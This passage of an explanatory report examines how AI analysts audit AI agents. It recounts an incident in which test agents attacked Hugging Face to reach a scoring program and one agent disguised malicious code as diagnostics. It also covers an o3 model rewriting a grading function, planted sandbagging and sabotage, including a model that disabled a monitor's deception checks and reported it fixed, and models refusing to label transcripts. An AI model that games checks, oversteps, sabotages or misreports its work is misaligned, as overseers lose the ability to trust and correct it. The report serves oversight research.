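The analysts helped most clearly in working out the agents' motives. Within four hours of the message board's creation, the agents had worked out how to generate the answer to any exercise, so they seemingly had no need to attack Hugging Face to steal answers. Analysts examined 100 agents that joined the attack around its busiest hour and judged that 97 were interested in the scoring program. This was the main motive for about 60, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely, so the exact numbers are uncertain,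 but the agents' messages and the history of their projects support the general conclusion.

Hugging Face also used AI analysts to work out the order of events from a log of more than 17,000 actions, according to its incident report, which is quoted in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident*. In a later account, quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, the company said that thousands of failed attempts had hidden the successful one and that reconstructing everything by hand was impractical.

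Albergotti concludes that using AI to counter AI came up short in its first real test. This is too harsh if the alternative was for three people to read a small sample of the transcripts. Greenblatt's conclusion is more careful. Greenblatt thinks the investigators understood the main events reasonably well, but that nobody has a good way to oversee large groups of agents, and that the problem is growing faster than AI's ability to help with it.

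That is an expert's judgement based largely on one incident, not a measured trend. Still, Greenblatt lists several reasons future cases may be harder. The agents in this case reasoned in ordinary language and were not generally much more capable than people, and future groups of agents could be much larger. The investigators also had no strong reason to think that their analysts would sabotage the work.

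### What OpenAI and the agents could have told them

No agent told a person about the incident, so an investigator who relied on the agents to report it would have learned almost nothing. The agent that submitted malicious code to Hugging Face described the code as temporary diagnostics.

OpenAI could not have given a full account at first either. On 4 July, heavy use by agents caused an outage in the software store. The company's security staff found a weakness in the store and replaced the store, which also erased an earlier message board. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra, takes OpenAI's report to mean that the staff who handled the outage did not know how extensively agents had been communicating. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, and agents had a new board the next day. According to Patel, when Hugging Face announced on 16 July that AI agents had attacked it, OpenAI did not know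 the agents were its own.

A developer can therefore be honest and still give a seriously incomplete account. OpenAI cooperated, and it supplied the larger set of transcripts after the investigators showed that the first set was incomplete. If the investigators had accepted the first set and asked analysts to summarise it, they would have had a detailed report on less than a third of the activity.

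The investigation still relied on the agents' own words, because much of the evidence consisted of their chains of thought and their messages to one another. These were useful because the agents often incriminated themselves.

The agents could also be sincerely wrong. They spent days trying to disguise their cheating because they had read that a model would check their transcripts for it. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had already generated. An analyst that believed the transcripts would have reported a safeguard that did not exist. The investigators needed information about OpenAI's systems, as well as the agents' reasoning, to correct that mistake.

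### How many alerts are false

Nobody had labelled the Hugging Face transcripts by hand, so the investigators could not calculate what share of the misconduct their analysts missed. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports a pilot study on transcripts that people had already labelled. The transcripts came from METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), which records agents working on software and research tasks. Some agents cheated on the scoring (reward hacking), and others deliberately underperformed (sandbagging).

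In one transcript, OpenAI's o3 had to build a program to solve a contest problem. It noticed that it shared some software with the grading program, and changed the grading function so that every submission would pass. All the analysts in the pilot caught this.

With a false-alarm rate of 5% on innocent transcripts, the best analysts in Hall and Thompson's tests caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. A year earlier, METR had found that the best analysts caught around 80–90% of misbehaviour at the same false-alarm rate. The sandbagging figure may not apply to real cases, because researchers typically produced the examples by telling a model to sabotage its task and then deleting the instruction from its reasoning.

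When misconduct is rare, most of an AI analyst's alerts can be false even if its false-alarm rate is only 5%. Suppose a company has 10,000 logs, of which 100 show misconduct, and its analyst flags 98% of those 100 and 5% of the other 9,900. It raises 98 true alerts and 495 false ones, so only about one alert in six is correct.

The table shows how much this depends on how common misconduct is. The analyst is equally accurate in every row. The last row roughly matches the number of Hugging Face transcripts and the number of agents that joined the attack.

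| Logs | Logs that show misconduct | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 10 | 500 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 98 | 495 | 17% |
| 1,300 | 700 | 686 | 30 | 96% |

An analyst that works well in an investigation, where people already know that something went wrong, may therefore overwhelm the staff who use it for routine monitoring. It could still save them a lot of work. If reviewing a log takes half an hour, the 593 alerts in the middle row would take about 300 hours, compared with 5,000 hours for all the logs. But an overseer who cannot tell true alerts from false ones gains much less, because acting on every alert would mean punishing or stopping five innocent agents for each guilty one.

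The company could have a second analyst review the alerts. If the second analyst were as accurate as the first and their errors were independent, about 96 true alerts and 25 false ones would remain. Many more false alerts would remain if both analysts misread the same innocent behaviour.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the analysts they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. The calculation is simple if the company knows both error rates:

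share of bad logs = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share of bad logs caught − false-alarm rate).

In the example, this is (0.0593 − 0.05) / (0.98 − 0.05), or 1%, which is correct. But when misconduct is rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate can change the estimate a lot. If the analyst has a false-alarm rate of 6% rather than 5% on the company's own logs, it will flag 692 of them, and the same formula will give about 2%, twice the true figure. The company would need people to label a sample of its logs before it could trust the estimate.

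Some models would not do the analysis. Hall and Thompson tried to include two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both refused to label the transcripts. The researchers suspect that different instructions would have solved this, but they kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. The Hugging Face investigators had a similar problem until OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its filters for hacking material. An outside overseer may therefore need the developer's permission both to get the evidence and to use a model that will analyze it.

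### Audits with planted flaws

Labelled transcripts test whether an analyst recognises misconduct in the text it is given. In a harder test, researchers plant a flaw in a model and the analyst has to work out what the flaw is.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They combined 14 behaviours with two ways of teaching each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess it. The analyst, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if another AI model judged any guess correct.

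The AI analyst succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool used another model to write many different openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text instead of replying as a chatbot. A tool that altered the investigated model's activations to make it more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

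The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. When the model had learned it from documents describing it, the best tool found it more than 80% of the time. The tool helped much less when the model had learned from examples, and hardly at all when the researchers had also used the stronger training against confession. Developers cannot assume that a real flaw would be as easy to find as one learned from documents.

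Some tools revealed useful clues when the researchers tested them separately, but did not improve the analyst's answers. The analyst used the tools too little, could not separate the clues from irrelevant material, or failed to work out what the clues implied. The analysts in the Hugging Face investigation had similar problems. They had most of the record but often missed what was important in it.

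The 58% success rate is also less useful to an overseer than it sounds, because they would receive ten suspicions and have to test each one to find out which, if any, was right. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the rate does not measure how often the analyst would raise a convincing suspicion about a model with no such behaviour.

On AuditBench, tools that read or altered activations did worse than the best tools that worked only with text. UK AISI found the reverse when one team trained models to sandbag and another tried to identify them. Asking the models to admit to sandbagging did not reliably work, and their answers did not reveal it because they closely imitated those of weaker models. Probes of the models' activations were much more promising. The right tool evidently depends on the flaw, which an auditor does not know in advance.

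Anthropic tested an AI analyst working with a person. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and included two harmless models for comparison. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one saboteur disabled the functions that checked for deception and reported that the monitor was fixed.

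The analyst put each model through about 700 scenarios, producing about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who did not know which of the five models were saboteurs, then had two hours to identify them and classified all five models correctly. The analyst's report and scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always recorded the sabotage, but it lost this evidence when it combined thousands of summaries into an overall report. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour.

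This result is encouraging for overseers, because a person needed to read only a small part of the record to correct a serious failure by the analyst. But the test included only five models, and the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. The test was also harder than a normal audit, because even the two harmless models behaved worse than the models Anthropic releases, which helped to conceal the saboteurs. Treutlein and colleagues believe the analyst would have succeeded alone if the comparison had been with a released model.

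Bowman could recognise the sabotage once he saw it, but this may not be possible in subtler cases. *Research sabotage in ML codebases* describes a subtler case, based on an experiment in which a model told to like owls passes this preference to another model through sequences of numbers. The sabotaged code uses four different animals and 1,000 training examples instead of 10,000, and the effect disappears. Either change could be an ordinary research decision. An analyst could describe both changes accurately and still not realise that they had reversed the result, unless it reran the experiment with the original settings.
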